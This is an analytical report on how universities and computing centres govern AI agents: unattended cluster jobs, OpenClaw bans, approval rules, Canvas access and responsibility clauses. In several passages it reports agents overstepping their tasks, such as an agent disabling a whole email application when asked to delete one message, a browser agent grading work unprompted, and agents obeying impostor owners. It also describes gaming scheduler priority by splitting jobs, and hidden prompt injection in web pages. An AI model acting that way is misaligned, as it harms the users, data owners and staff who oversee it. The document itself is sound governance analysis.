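| NERSC | Advised against | Its guidance opposes unsupervised operation |
| Claridge (Utah) | Unclear | Agents may submit jobs, but he gives no limit on autonomy |
| Kempner Institute | Probably | Unattended runs are possible with permissions and limits set in advance |

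The Purdue and Arizona policies are very different in tone but lead to nearly the same answer for the researcher. The answers differ more during the day, when Purdue would let an agent try ten repairs to a plotting script while the user works on something else, but Arizona would require approval along the way.

NERSC's container is little help here because it has no network connection, so an agent inside it probably could not reach the scheduler. If the harness were also inside the container, it could not reach a model hosted by an outside company either.

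Even the Kempner permission is uncertain. The user would have to allow the job-submission command in advance and argue that 240 jobs are not "unbounded" because the run has a fixed end. The researcher is also subject to FASRC's rules, which require active monitoring of the session, and that is hard to do while asleep.

Arizona's rule allows a slower version. The researcher could approve the first 40 jobs in the evening, submit them together as a job array, and go through the results with the agent in the morning. This would complete one round instead of six.

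### How an agent differs from a script that resubmits jobs

Researchers left scripts running overnight long before AI agents existed. A short script can submit 40 training jobs, wait for the results, choose the best settings and submit 40 more jobs with similar settings, without anyone approving each submission. Fred Hutch lists hyperparameter tuning, the search for good training settings, among the standard uses that are generally acceptable.

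Zheng and colleagues distinguish agents from older workflow systems by who decides the next step, and when. Some older systems already adapt as they run. Colmena, for example, chooses simulations based on intermediate results, but people programmed the logic for those choices beforehand. An agent decides what to do by interpreting each result. It might change the learning rate, rewrite the code that loads the data, install a package, or delete old output to make space. A careful reader can work out what a script is able to do, but has no comparable way to check an agent in advance.

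An agent doesn't always use this freedom. According to the experiment log in Safdar and Saadeldin's paper, 40 of the agent's 42 first-phase experiments changed only configuration values, as an ordinary tuning program might. It made more changes to the code itself later. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two agents proposed configurations in a fixed format, and an ordinary program expanded each agent's three to five proposals per cycle into about 25. An agent limited to proposing configurations this way creates about as much risk as a script, but Arizona's definition would probably still cover it.

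The definition may also cover some tools that Arizona surely doesn't want to ban. A Bayesian tuner uses a statistical model to choose the next settings to try and can submit the jobs itself, so it is arguably an "AI-enabled application" that repeatedly submits jobs based on earlier results. Arizona exempts machine learning when it is the computational workload, but a tuner's model directs the workload. Limiting the definition to systems based on language models would exclude such tuners.

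Events are also harder to reconstruct after an agent has run than after a script has, which is Arizona's worry. A script is a record of its own instructions, whereas an agent's reasons exist only in its session. For *ASCEND* (2026), a system in which an agent on a laptop runs work on a cluster, the author preserved the code, logs and job identifiers from four test cases, but not the agent's session transcripts. If transcripts can be lost in a published evaluation, they will be lost in some ordinary research too. A centre could reduce the problem by requiring users to keep transcripts of unattended runs.

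A script can easily put more load on a cluster than an agent. If all 40 jobs fail because of a misspelled file name, a simple loop will submit the same jobs again, while an agent will probably read the error message. Existing rules already deal with this kind of waste. Virginia Tech's *Acceptable Use Policy* warns that staff may kill jobs that break its rules and that resubmitting them can lead to repeated termination. This works equally well for scripts and agents. The case for a separate rule on agents therefore rests mainly on the range of things they might do, much less on the number of jobs they submit.

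Fred Hutch's approach uses this difference. An AI tool can write the tuning loop, the researcher can read it, and the script can then run all night. The researcher still gets six rounds, but only within the range of settings the script allows, which is often enough for ordinary tuning.

### What a ban costs and whether it works

The delay from requiring approval depends on how long the jobs take. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the median run took about two and a half hours, and the agent waited for each job to finish before planning the next. Suppose someone had to approve every submission and was available from nine to six each day. If jobs ended at random times, the next submission would wait an average of 4.7 hours for approval. Over 150 jobs, this would add about 700 hours, or four weeks, to a project that took ten weeks.

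That is a substantial delay, although some of it might be useful. The last 12 experiments in the project's first phase brought no improvement. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to scientific literature and changed several other things at the same time. An agent that reaches such a point at midnight may keep using GPUs until morning, whereas a person would have stopped to think. Even this very independent agent had some supervision, since Safdar and Saadeldin spent one to two hours a day watching for failures during active phases.

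Arizona's rule also affects work during the day, because it covers individual commands as well as jobs. At the median rate on the Harvard cluster, an agent working for eight hours would issue about 1,700 commands. Many of these would only read files, but most people won't carefully check even a tenth of the total. The likely result is the approval fatigue that NERSC describes, with users approving everything while the centre believes somebody is reviewing the commands.

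Enforcement is difficult for the same reason. The user approves actions inside the harness, which may run on a laptop, so staff see the commands but not who approved them. Software and written advice also encourage users to supervise agents less. For example, the Rashid Lab's cluster guide suggests starting Claude in a persistent session, letting it set up the Slurm jobs, and disconnecting while they run.

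A ban that staff can rarely enforce still has some value. Careful users will follow it, and a centre that finds a runaway agent will not have to argue about whether the user supervised it adequately. For a centre with few staff and no technical controls, this may be reason enough to start with Arizona's rule and relax it later.

### What permission costs other users

The overnight run probably affects the researcher's own colleagues first. Its 240 GPU-hours come out of the project's allocation. At many centres, heavy use by one member also lowers the priority of the whole group's later jobs, because the scheduler counts all members' usage towards the group's fair share. Other groups are affected if the cluster is full, but no more than they would be by 240 GPU-hours of jobs written by a person.

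Allocations don't account for the load that agents put on the scheduler. Zheng and colleagues found that the median time between cancellations was 3.2 minutes for agents and 32.5 minutes for people, and FASRC had already noticed frequent increases in load from this kind of rapid trial and error. Agents also often run a separate loop to check on each job. Aalto University's sample instructions for agents set a minimum of 15 seconds between queries. At that interval, one loop makes 2,160 queries in nine hours, and separate loops for 40 jobs make 86,400.

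Much of this load is unnecessary. Safdar and Saadeldin told their agent to stop after submitting a job, and a small program restarted it when the job's log showed that the job had finished. *Diamond Agent* (2026), a system for running agents across several supercomputers, also restarts the agent when a job finishes. A centre that permits unattended runs could reasonably require this, and could offer a ready-made script to do it.

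A more difficult problem is that agents may exploit any favourable treatment. Zheng and colleagues suggest that short trial jobs should start quickly, because a series of experiments may be waiting for them. But they warn that an agent could then divide a long computation into many five-minute pieces to gain priority. People could do this too, but most would find it too tedious.

Damage to files is harder to quantify. An agent with permission to edit a script can usually also delete the group's data, and if it runs overnight, nobody will be there to stop it. This is a good reason to set separate rules for destructive commands and job submissions. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* does this by requiring confirmation before any deletion or other change that is hard to undo, and an explicit time limit on every job.

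### Approving a budget instead of each command

*ASCEND* suggests a workable compromise. The author set the goal and approved resource requests, while the agent wrote code, submitted jobs, read the error logs, fixed the faults and resubmitted. The user therefore made a few decisions that affected other people and did not have to approve every command. The paper reports only four cases, all run by its author, so the arrangement is worth trying, but there is little evidence that it is safe.

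For the overnight run, the researcher would approve a budget in the evening. A policy could read: "A user may leave an agent unattended only within limits on jobs, computing time and finishing time that the user sets beforehand and that the agent cannot change. The agent may not delete or overwrite files outside its working directory during the run." A limit written only in an instruction file would not qualify under the words "cannot change". This keeps the most useful part of Arizona's rule on prompts.

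Under such a clause, the researcher could allow the agent 240 jobs and 240 GPU-hours until seven in the morning. The agent might still waste all of them, but the researcher would have accepted that risk, and the project's leader could have ruled it out in advance by setting a lower limit for the group. A centre has a much weaker case for allowing the run if it cannot enforce such limits or help its users to do so.

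## Setting rules for university devices, accounts and teaching systems

Clusters can limit an agent's jobs and GPU-hours because the scheduler counts both. No similar limit works for an agent that reads a lecturer's email, and one message to the wrong student can do more harm than a wasted night of computing. University IT offices have therefore focused on which agents people may use, and on which devices and accounts. Several began by banning or discouraging a single product, OpenClaw.

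### The bans on OpenClaw

OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and can instruct through chat applications, appeared in November 2025. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the project was first called ClawdBot, then Moltbot after a naming conflict with Anthropic's Claude, and finally OpenClaw. At first, some universities treated it like any other program with a security flaw. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), dated 4 February, describes a flaw that security researchers had found a few days earlier.

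The response in China was much stronger. Reuters reported on 11 March that government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, although several local governments had been promoting it. A national alert the day before had warned that weak default settings could lead to leaked credentials, deleted data and malicious plugins (TechNode, *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw*, 2026).

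More than a dozen Chinese universities issued notices about the AI agent OpenClaw between 9 and 12 March, according to *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent* (Blackwell, 2026), an article on an academic jobs site. The notices it lists range from a full ban to permission with conditions, though the headline calls them bans. Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned OpenClaw from campus, ordered users to uninstall it and wipe its data, and scanned for violations. Anhui Normal University told people not to deploy it unless they had to. Jiangsu Normal University allowed it on isolated virtual machines or cloud servers, and Wuhan University of Science and Technology required prior approval.

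Two universities' notices are milder still. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a notice on using OpenClaw safely, recommends keeping it off one's main work computer. It warns that strangers who charge to install the program may add a back door, and that OpenClaw can run up bills because it contacts the model at intervals even when the user is doing nothing. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查* is a checklist for people who already run OpenClaw. They should check whether the program accepts connections from the whole network, set an access token of at least 32 random characters, and run it under an account with few rights.

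The checklist also explains why a university might care about a student's private laptop. OpenClaw requires no login by default, so anyone who can reach it over the campus network can operate it. An exposed installation therefore endangers other people on the network as well as its owner.

By November, some Chinese universities were giving students the means to run agents. Yicai Global's *Chinese Universities Hand Out Free Tokens as AI Becomes Campus Essential* (2026) reports that Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications gave each of nearly 10,000 new students a virtual server with AI models installed, where they can develop agents. This does not mean a ban was lifted, since Blackwell does not name the university among those that issued notices in March. A separate server keeps an agent away from the files on a student's laptop, which is roughly what Jiangsu Normal had asked for.

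Outside mainland China, the rules are easier to compare because most of the universities publish them. The University of Alaska lists OpenClaw with TeamViewer, WeChat and WhatsApp as unauthorised software, citing security risks, legal risks and possible copyright problems. Its IT departments monitor devices for these programs. CUHK's notice also covers OpenClaw's "variants" and prohibits users from processing any personal data with agentic tools. The notice was still online in late November.

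It is unclear whether Colorado State University bans OpenClaw. On its security page, the university only advises people not to use it, but Claw Times, a news site, reports the full advisory as a ban. According to Claw Times, the university told anyone who had connected OpenClaw to a university account to revoke the program's access to services such as Microsoft 365 and Canvas, and recommended checking sent mail and calendars for unexpected actions. Revoking access matters because uninstalling a program does not necessarily cancel its permissions.

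### Helsinki's reasons and its research exception

The University of Helsinki explains its decision more fully than most. It cites ethics, information security, data protection and risk management, and says the danger comes from how OpenClaw works and how much access it has, especially to personal data and non-public university information. Staff had found installations on centrally managed devices, and interest in the software was growing, although nobody had reported any damage. The university judged the risk too high to accept.

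A study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern, as described by Claw Times, supports some of this concern. In simulated environments, OpenClaw agents obeyed people who only pretended to be their owners, and one agent disabled an entire email application after a request to delete a single message. These tests don't show how often such things happen in ordinary use, but a university could reasonably decide not to risk its staff's email.

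Helsinki's ban also covers "similar personal agent platforms", such as IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot. The university worries that OpenClaw may return under another name, which supports reading the ban as limited to copies and closely related software. But the wording could also cover a commercial product that does the same things. The university would do well to clarify whether it does before someone installs such a product.

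Researchers who study AI can ask the dean of the Faculty of Science for permission to use an agent. If they get it, they must isolate the environment, create separate accounts with limited rights for the agent, and give it only information that is entirely open or synthetic. A group testing whether agents fall for prompt injection could meet these conditions by filling a new mailbox with invented messages. The exception hardly helps researchers who want to use an agent for their own work. A historian who wants help sorting real correspondence, for example, could not meet the conditions and has no ground for applying, because the exception is for AI research.

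Colorado State has a broader exception, if Claw Times describes it correctly. Any researcher who considers OpenClaw essential can apply, stating the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the proposed safeguards and how long the use will last. The time limit is worth copying, since an exception with no end date tends to stay in force after the project ends.

### Bans on devices and bans on accounts

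| University | Where its OpenClaw rule applies | How to get permission |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska | University-owned devices | No exception stated, but users can request a software review |
| Helsinki | Centrally managed devices | From a dean, for AI research only |
| CUHK | Machines connected to the campus network | None stated |
| Colorado State | University devices and accounts | Through the IT help desk, according to Claw Times |

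Suppose a doctoral student installs OpenClaw on her own laptop at home and connects it to her university mailbox. The bans at Alaska and Helsinki do not cover the laptop because the university neither owns nor manages it. CUHK's rule on installation applies only on the campus network, but its rule on personal data still applies because almost any mailbox contains personal data. Colorado State's advice covers her because it includes accounts. Data protection rules might still forbid the connection at all four universities, but she would have to work that out herself.

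Mid Sweden University has better wording for this case. Its *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) bans three web browsers with built-in agents, including on private devices when people use them for work through the university's network, cloud services or remote connections. The rule depends on what the device connects to, regardless of who owns it.

In October, OpenAI announced agents that need no installation. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Introduces Dots, AI Agents that Continue Working Between User Conversations* (2026) describes them as running on their own cloud computers and using connected applications to continue assignments while the user is away. A professor could give such an agent access to university mail without putting any software on a university device. A ban on installing agents would not prevent this, and a scan of the professor's laptop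 would not detect the agent.

Universities can still control how outside applications connect to university accounts. Microsoft 365, for instance, lets administrators require approval before an outside application can read a mailbox. A rule about accounts is therefore often easier to enforce than one about private devices.

### Rules that depend on approval

Most American universities that have written about agents require approval rather than ban them outright, but they differ on what needs approval and who gives it.

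The University of Missouri System's *Responsible Use of AI Tools*, dated May 2026, tells faculty and staff not to use agentic features unless the institution has explicitly approved them, and to avoid connecting AI tools to email, storage or teaching systems without a review. Its approved tools are the institutional version of ChatGPT and the enterprise version of Microsoft Copilot. ChatGPT has an agent mode, and the guidance leaves open whether approval of the product covers it. The rule on agentic features suggests that it does not, but many users will assume that it does.

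The Missouri page is also unclear about how serious a breach would be. It lists agentic AI under the heading "Prohibited or High-Risk", but elsewhere advises "extreme caution" until approval comes. Staff cannot tell whether unapproved use is an offence or merely unwise. A university that wants to forbid a use should state the ban in one place and keep the wording consistent.

The University of Kansas recommends one product, Microsoft Copilot Studio, and asks for an IT review before anyone deploys a custom agent built with it. Users may not let agents control active sessions in critical systems, including clinical, finance and research systems. Kansas lists Claude Code as an example of an agent, so a researcher who runs it in a terminal session on a university cluster may be breaking a rule that the university probably wrote with administrative databases in mind.

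The University of Minnesota's information security team reviews both the vendor and the intended use. The university's *Agentic AI Risks and User Responsibilities* requires a new review whenever the use changes significantly or the product changes, particularly when a new version of the model comes out. This is the most careful of these rules, since a new model can behave differently under the same product name, but it also takes a lot of staff time. If the university used ten such products and each changed its model four times a year, the team would have to do 40 reviews a year in addition to those for new products.

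Millersville University, in Pennsylvania, reduces that work by sorting agents by risk. Its *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a binding policy with baseline rules for all AI and a separate section for agentic systems. Every deployment needs a sponsoring department and a named human supervisor. Low-risk agents, such as scheduling assistants, require only notice to the IT office, which records them in an inventory. Agents that answer messages or advise students using limited data need a departmental review. Those that influence grades, admissions, financial aid or employment need a formal review by specialists in security, data governance and risk. Agents must also keep activity logs, and a person must be able to stop them immediately.

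These requirements suit an agent that a department sets up for other people to use. They fit less well when a lecturer runs a coding agent on a laptop for an afternoon. The definition also covers that agent because it performs multi-step tasks independently, so on a literal reading the lecturer needs a sponsor and an inventory entry. Few people will register an afternoon's work, so such a policy should specify whether personal use counts as a deployment.

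The University of Vermont mostly leaves the decision to the user. Its *Agentic AI Guidance*, last updated on 31 August 2026 and marked as an early release, has a checklist of seven questions, such as what data the agent can reach and what could go wrong if it misunderstands the task. People should use approved tools and university-managed accounts, and the university publishes central settings for Claude Code.

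These differences affect even ordinary uses, such as an agent that answers students' emails about deadlines. At Missouri, a lecturer would need approval for the feature and a review of its connection to the mailbox. Minnesota would review the vendor, because the vendor would have access to university data. Millersville would probably treat the agent as a moderate risk and leave it to the department. At Vermont, the lecturer could use an approved tool but would have to supervise it and review what it wrote about people.

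All these rules assume that the university has an approved agent. The University of Pennsylvania's law school had no university-managed agent as of May 2026, according to Wagner's *Agentic AI Security*. The university's version of ChatGPT could effectively only chat, so faculty bought their own subscriptions and claimed the cost back from research accounts. If a university in this position allows only approved tools, it in effect bans agents, and some of its staff will use them anyway through personal accounts that it cannot see.

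### Agents in Canvas

In teaching systems, an agent that opens a course page can read other people's data and do a student's work. These are separate problems, and a single rule rarely solves both.

The University of Missouri System tells people not to open Canvas or related tools with an unapproved agent. It points out that an agent may pick up restricted information such as the class roster, so one student's browser can expose the names of everyone on the course. The rule applies equally to teachers, and Missouri mentions a report that the Comet browser logged in to Canvas and began grading and writing feedback without being asked.

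Such a rule will do little about cheating, because a student willing to let an agent take a quiz will not be deterred by a rule about browsers. Missouri therefore gives teachers separate advice. They can use monitoring software for purely online tests and a locked-down browser for computer tests in the classroom, return to paper quizzes in classes that meet in person, and ask students for recordings of under five minutes explaining how they worked. Kansas suggests a locked-down browser for online exams, but says only that it helps to limit "some AI agents". Students have to install the browser first, so teachers need to give them notice.

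Missouri admits that nobody can now be certain a human did the work in a purely online course. It also warns that constant suspicion can damage teaching at least as much as AI does. These are good reasons to change assignments before adding more surveillance.

The IT office cannot solve the problem by controlling devices either. Wharton considers limiting sensitive systems to university-managed computers, on which staff can block agents. But students generally use their own machines and need Canvas, so Wharton expects to have to let those machines, and the agents on them, into such systems. Detection is also unreliable because many agents imitate human behaviour and some can solve CAPTCHAs.

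A university's acceptable-use policy could require students and staff to protect other people's data in Canvas, while each course sets its own rules on whether agents may help with assignments. Grading also needs a university-level rule, because students cannot see whether a teacher used an agent. Millersville already requires a person to verify significant academic decisions before they take effect.

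### Naming a product, a capability or a level of autonomy

A rule that names a product is the easiest to follow. People know whether they have installed OpenClaw, and staff can search for it. But product names change quickly. OpenClaw was on its third name by early February, about three months after its launch.

Mid Sweden's ban shows another way such a rule can become outdated. The university prohibited OpenAI's Atlas browser on 17 February. According to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* (2026), the company planned to announce the browser's closure on 9 July and shut it down on 9 August, so this part of the ban applied to an available product for less than six months. But The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026) reports that Atlas's functions moved into a Chrome extension, while a new feature of the ChatGPT desktop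 program can click, type and move files across applications.

Mid Sweden also requires formal approval for any AI tool that staff use for work, so the extension still needs approval. Alaska similarly defines unauthorised software as anything it has not approved, licensed or legally authorised. In both policies, the named products are best treated as examples of a more general rule, but a user who reads only the names could easily conclude that everything else is allowed.

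Rules based on capability don't need revising when a product is renamed. UCLA Health's *Note on Agentic AI Tools* bars all agents that operate a computer with little input, including those from Anthropic and OpenAI, and names OpenClaw as the best-known example.

A capability rule is weak because it covers more software every year. Kansas notes that many browsers now include agent functions, and Missouri expects them in operating systems. A strict ban would eventually apply to the standard software on every university laptop, so the university would have to list exceptions, which would again be product names. Kansas's advisory is already very broad. It applies to any AI system that can access university networks, view the screen or take actions. Since any one of these is enough, the advisory taken literally covers an ordinary chatbot on the campus Wi-Fi.

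The third choice is to limit how independently an agent may work. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots* prohibits unsupervised actions that involve sensitive data, money or changes to systems. The rule applies regardless of who makes the agent or whether it runs in a browser or in the cloud, so it should need little revision. But staff can seldom check compliance, because the same program may comply or break the rule depending on whether its user is supervising it.

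Vermont's rule also depends on what counts as supervision. Some agents decide for themselves which actions need the user's consent. Wharton considers this insufficient unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk for the data and systems involved. Vermont's rule would be stronger with a similar sentence, since a user could otherwise claim to have supervised an agent that never asked for consent.

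For a whole university, the main rule should probably be based on an agent's capabilities, and the agent's autonomy should determine which actions need a person's approval. Such a rule might read: "Nobody may connect an AI agent to a university account, or to a system that holds other people's data, without approval from the IT office. This applies on every device, whoever owns it. A person must approve each message the agent sends and each record it changes." A separate list can then name the products the office has approved or refused.

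### Wharton's two forms of policy

The right place for that list depends on how the university writes its policy. Wharton drafted two forms. In the direct form, the policy itself allows agents to reach systems and data only through routes the university has designed and documented for them, and never through a person's own login session. In the indirect form, a short policy points users to separate guidelines.

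The direct form is harder to misunderstand, and a user who has accepted the policy cannot claim to have missed a second document. It also has a sensible default, which bars agents from any system that has no documented route for them. Wharton proposes that people who break the rule should at least lose access to the system concerned until someone fixes the problem. Wharton prefers the indirect form for now only because the tools and the ways of authorising them are still changing.

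Wharton could set a standard for its own members, but it would like the university to adopt either form. Everyone at Penn uses the same login, so a rule that bound only the business school would not cover a law student whose agent opened the same system.

Other universities already use versions of the indirect form. The University of Central Oklahoma's *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Standard* gets its authority from the university's general technology policy and is enforced through it. In June, the University of Guelph, in Canada, replaced its 2024 guideline on generative AI with its *Artificial Intelligence Acceptable Use Guideline* (2026), which has a table of permitted and unauthorised uses and a section on particular cases, including agents. The university intends to update the table and the section as new uses appear.

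Universities that publish both guidance and a binding policy have to work to keep the two consistent. The University of Georgia published its *UGA Guidance on Acceptable Use of AI* in early 2025 and revised one section in August 2026 to match its binding AI policy on categories of data. The guidance now opens with a note that the policy prevails wherever the two differ, and Caltech's summary for cluster users opens with a similar note.

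The guideline also needs a schedule for review. Wharton suggests reviewing its recommended set-up for agents every quarter or every year, but even a quarter can be too long. Staff who reviewed their list on 1 July would have missed the announcement about Atlas by eight days and kept the browser on the list until October, almost eight weeks after it stopped working. The office that keeps the list should therefore be able to change it between reviews, without asking a committee, whenever a vendor discontinues a product or adds an agent to an approved one.

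## Writing the clause that says who is responsible

A university can quickly remove a product from its approved list, but its rule on who is responsible for an agent should apply to any agent, including one that nobody approved. Computing centres have mostly chosen user-only accountability, meaning that the account holder alone is responsible for whatever an agent does under the account. Seven of them publish rules with similar wording, but the differences could decide who is blamed in a dispute, and hardly any of the seven rules covers who pays.

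### Seven versions of the rule

Purdue RCAC has the bluntest clause, which makes users accountable for everything an agent does under their account, "exactly as if you had typed it yourself." The University of Arizona similarly treats an AI tool's actions under a researcher's account as the researcher's own.

This wording treats the agent's actions as the user's own, which goes further than making the user responsible for them. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite, but is not treated as having bitten anyone. A person who types a command that deletes a colleague's data is either malicious or careless. The user may be neither if an agent issues the same command after being told to leave the folder alone. A disciplinary panel that took Purdue's words literally would have no reason to ask what precautions the user took.

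Wisconsin's CHTC avoids the problem by stating that "the agent did it" does not remove responsibility for excessive resource use, data deletion, exposed credentials, scheduler load or storage problems. This is enough for most centres. A list of harms is easy for users to understand, although CHTC's omits some serious ones, such as breaking an agreement with whoever supplied the data.

NERSC instead lists what its users remain responsible for: prompts, commands, code, data access and modification, resource usage, software installation and outside network activity "performed by or through the agent." The word "through" seems to make users responsible for prompt injection as well, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page is acting through the agent. Purdue's "everything" presumably has the same effect. None of the seven clauses mentions prompt injection, and a centre that wants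 users to bear this risk should tell them so.

Arizona's clause also covers actions that AI tools only recommend, so a researcher who copies a command from a chatbot and runs it is responsible for the result. This was surely true already, but it is useful to have it in writing.

The clauses also differ in whom they name. Most name the user or account holder, but Aalto University places responsibility on "the person operating the AI agent." These are nearly always the same person, but they might differ if a postdoc left an agent running and asked a student to give it instructions overnight. The postdoc would be responsible under an account-holder rule, while the student could be responsible under Aalto's. Naming the account holder is more practical, because system records show which account issued a command but not who was at the keyboard. LUMI makes users responsible for "their AI agents",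 and both Finnish centres add that the agent cannot be held accountable.

Harvard's FASRC has the longest clause. The account holder is responsible for the agent's access to restricted data and for any data loss or leak it causes on a file system. The account holder must also review "skills" before using them. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Aalto also tells users to read every instruction and script in a skill, but does not include the review in its responsibility clause. It is reasonable to ask users to review a two-page text file, but many will skim a skill with several hundred lines of code. After an incident, FASRC could point out that they had accepted responsibility for checking it.

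FASRC's clause makes users responsible for *monitoring* their agents, the agents' use of paid services and of the cluster, and "any associated costs." It does not specify who pays those costs. FASRC also states that using personal accounts or API keys for work on the cluster does not comply with Harvard policy, so the bill will usually go to the lab or the university.

Finally, FASRC makes users responsible if an agent breaches a data use agreement, the contract under which an organisation such as a hospital or government office lets researchers use its data. The university normally signs these agreements, so even if FASRC makes the researcher answer to Harvard for a breach, the hospital can still hold Harvard responsible.

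### What the centres offer in return

Aalto offers its users the most help. If either side suspects that something went wrong with an agent, staff are "happy to check the logs with you." The centre runs a daily online help session, a separate login server for coding tools, and a search service that lets agents look up the cluster's documentation. In exchange, it asks users to tell staff which agent they use and how. These offers of help are probably not enforceable. Aalto also states that it has no officially approved way to use AI agents on its systems, so its users are responsible for tools that the university tolerates but has not endorsed.

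Purdue publishes settings for each harness that block the most dangerous operations. The settings help, but if a user installs them exactly as published and the agent still deletes a shared folder, Purdue's clause holds the user accountable. NERSC addresses this problem openly by describing its page as general guidance, "not guarantees about correctness, security, performance, or resource usage," so a user who follows all the advice still bears the risk that it was wrong.

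LUMI does not support third-party tools or back up the supercomputer's file systems, and it asks users to examine an agent's error messages carefully before they submit a support ticket. It does point users to a service that gives agents access to LUMI's documentation.

Arizona expects researchers to help staff work out what an agent did. After stopping an agent, the centre will contact the affected user "when practical." Each side needs the other's records, since staff hold the system logs and the user holds the session transcript. A fairer policy would require both to keep their records for a fixed time and show them to each other.

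| Centre | Who answers | What the wording adds | What the centre offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue RCAC | The user | Treats the agent's commands as typed by the user | Ready-made harness settings |
| CHTC | The user | Rules out "The agent did it" as an excuse | Sample lines for an instruction file |
| NERSC | The user | Covers activity "through" the agent | Detailed guidance, without guarantees |
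| LUMI | The user | States that the agent cannot be accountable | A documentation service for agents |
| Aalto University | The person operating the agent | States that the AI cannot be accountable | Help with logs, daily help sessions, a separate login server |
| University of Arizona | The user | Covers recommended actions, and a duty to help investigations | Contact after an intervention, when practical |
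| FASRC | The account holder | Covers data loss, leaks, skills, cost monitoring and data agreements | Office hours and advice on data agreements |

Wharton has thought hardest about what an institution owes its users. It assumes that users are accountable for whatever an agent does on their behalf, but its guidelines also state that a typical user, even with training, cannot reasonably work out the right controls across several systems. Wharton therefore wants documented routes for agents, and it wants every service with agent functions to tell users what those functions are, how much the agent can do alone, and what users are responsible for. It also wants systems to record who authorised what and to let people revoke an agent's access.

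Wharton argues that because users answer for the agent, no agent may work on their behalf without their informed consent. The cluster clauses do not account for a vendor adding agent functions to an editor in an update. A researcher may then be running an agent without knowing it, and would still be responsible for it at Purdue. For now, Wharton's list is a set of recommendations to the university, so a user cannot rely on it.

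### The principal investigator's share

Nearly all these clauses name one responsible person, but a research project also has a leader who may share the responsibility. ACCESS makes principal investigators responsible for "the conduct of people they add" to a project. They must also remove members who are no longer authorised and ensure that project members follow ACCESS's rules.

The policy, dated 9 December 2025, has no rule on agents that run commands, so a PI answers for an agent only indirectly, through the student who started it. The policy does say that users may not let any other person, "nor automated processes not initiated by you", use their accounts at the participating centres. This wording clearly allows an agent that the account holder starts. It is less clear whether it also allows a helper that the agent launches, or an agent that runs on a timer weeks after its owner has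 forgotten it. The sensible reading is that the account holder initiated both, since otherwise many ordinary scheduled scripts would also break the rule.

ACCESS also lets PIs regulate, suspend or end a member's access, and members agree to comply with the PI's instructions. If a PI tells a group not to let agents submit jobs unattended, each member has therefore already agreed to follow that instruction. Probably few PIs know this. A PI who has never given any instruction on agents will also find it harder to argue, after an incident, that they met their duty to ensure good conduct.

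Arizona's wording brings in the PI differently, perhaps by accident. Under its policy, using AI does not transfer responsibility for actions performed with a user's "credentials or computing allocation." A student's job runs under the student's credentials, but the allocation usually belongs to the PI, so the clause, read literally, could keep both responsible for the same job. Arizona probably had one person in mind, and a centre that borrows the sentence should decide which person it means.

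The PI often pays even when the clause makes someone else responsible. At the University of Maine, for example, if a student's agent reserves 64 processors for a weekend by mistake, the student is responsible but the PI gets the bill.

FASRC refers users who are unsure about running an agent on restricted data to their PI. It doesn't explain what happens if the PI approves and the agent then leaks the data. As the policy is worded, the account holder remains responsible. A student should at least get the PI's approval in writing, and a policy could easily require it.

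### What the electronic-agent statutes cover

The cluster policies hold only the user accountable, as a condition of using the machine. Wharton also claims a legal basis for this. Its guidelines rely partly on the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model law for US states from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Pennsylvania's version dates from 1999, according to the Commonwealth's *Electronic Signature Policy* (2025). Wharton argues that UETA's provisions on electronic agents also apply within Penn's systems, so users are accountable for what agents do on their behalf.

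The passage Wharton then quotes comes from the federal Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (E-SIGN) of 2000, not from UETA. It concerns contracts in "interstate or foreign commerce" and matches 15 U.S.C. 7001(h) word for word. The nearest equivalent in UETA is Section 14, under which the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

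The wrong citation does little harm by itself, because the two statutes cover mostly the same subjects and E-SIGN allows a state that adopts UETA to apply it in place of the federal rule. But anyone who copies Wharton's paragraph should correct the citation.

More seriously, the quoted passage doesn't support Wharton's conclusion. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because software helped to make it, "so long as" the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound." Wharton uses the passage to show that an agent's actions belong to the user, but the rule applies only if some other law has already established that.

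Wharton would find better support in UETA's official comments. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in one comment that an electronic agent is a tool, and that whoever uses a tool is normally responsible for what it produces. Under another comment, the actions of a person's electronic agent count as the person's own. This is close to what the computing centres have written.

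Even so, the comments are an uncertain foundation, because they are based on the idea that a tool has no will of its own and on the assumption that a program stays within its preset instructions. The drafters saw in 1999 that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its instructions, and they left it to the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened. The definition also covers only software that works "without review or action by an individual," so an agent whose user approves every command, as Arizona requires, may not qualify.

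UETA applies only to transactions, which it defines as dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs. It removes obstacles to conducting those transactions electronically but does not change general contract law.

Suppose a student's agent needs weather data, finds a paid service and clicks "I agree", and the service's website accepts the order automatically. Under Section 14 of UETA, this can form a valid contract even though nobody at the university has seen the terms. Whether it binds the student, the lab or the university depends on who had authority to buy, which other law determines. If the agent ordered 1,000 files when the student needed 100, the student would have to rely on the general law of mistake. UETA's special right to cancel protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software, but here the student's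 own software made the mistake.

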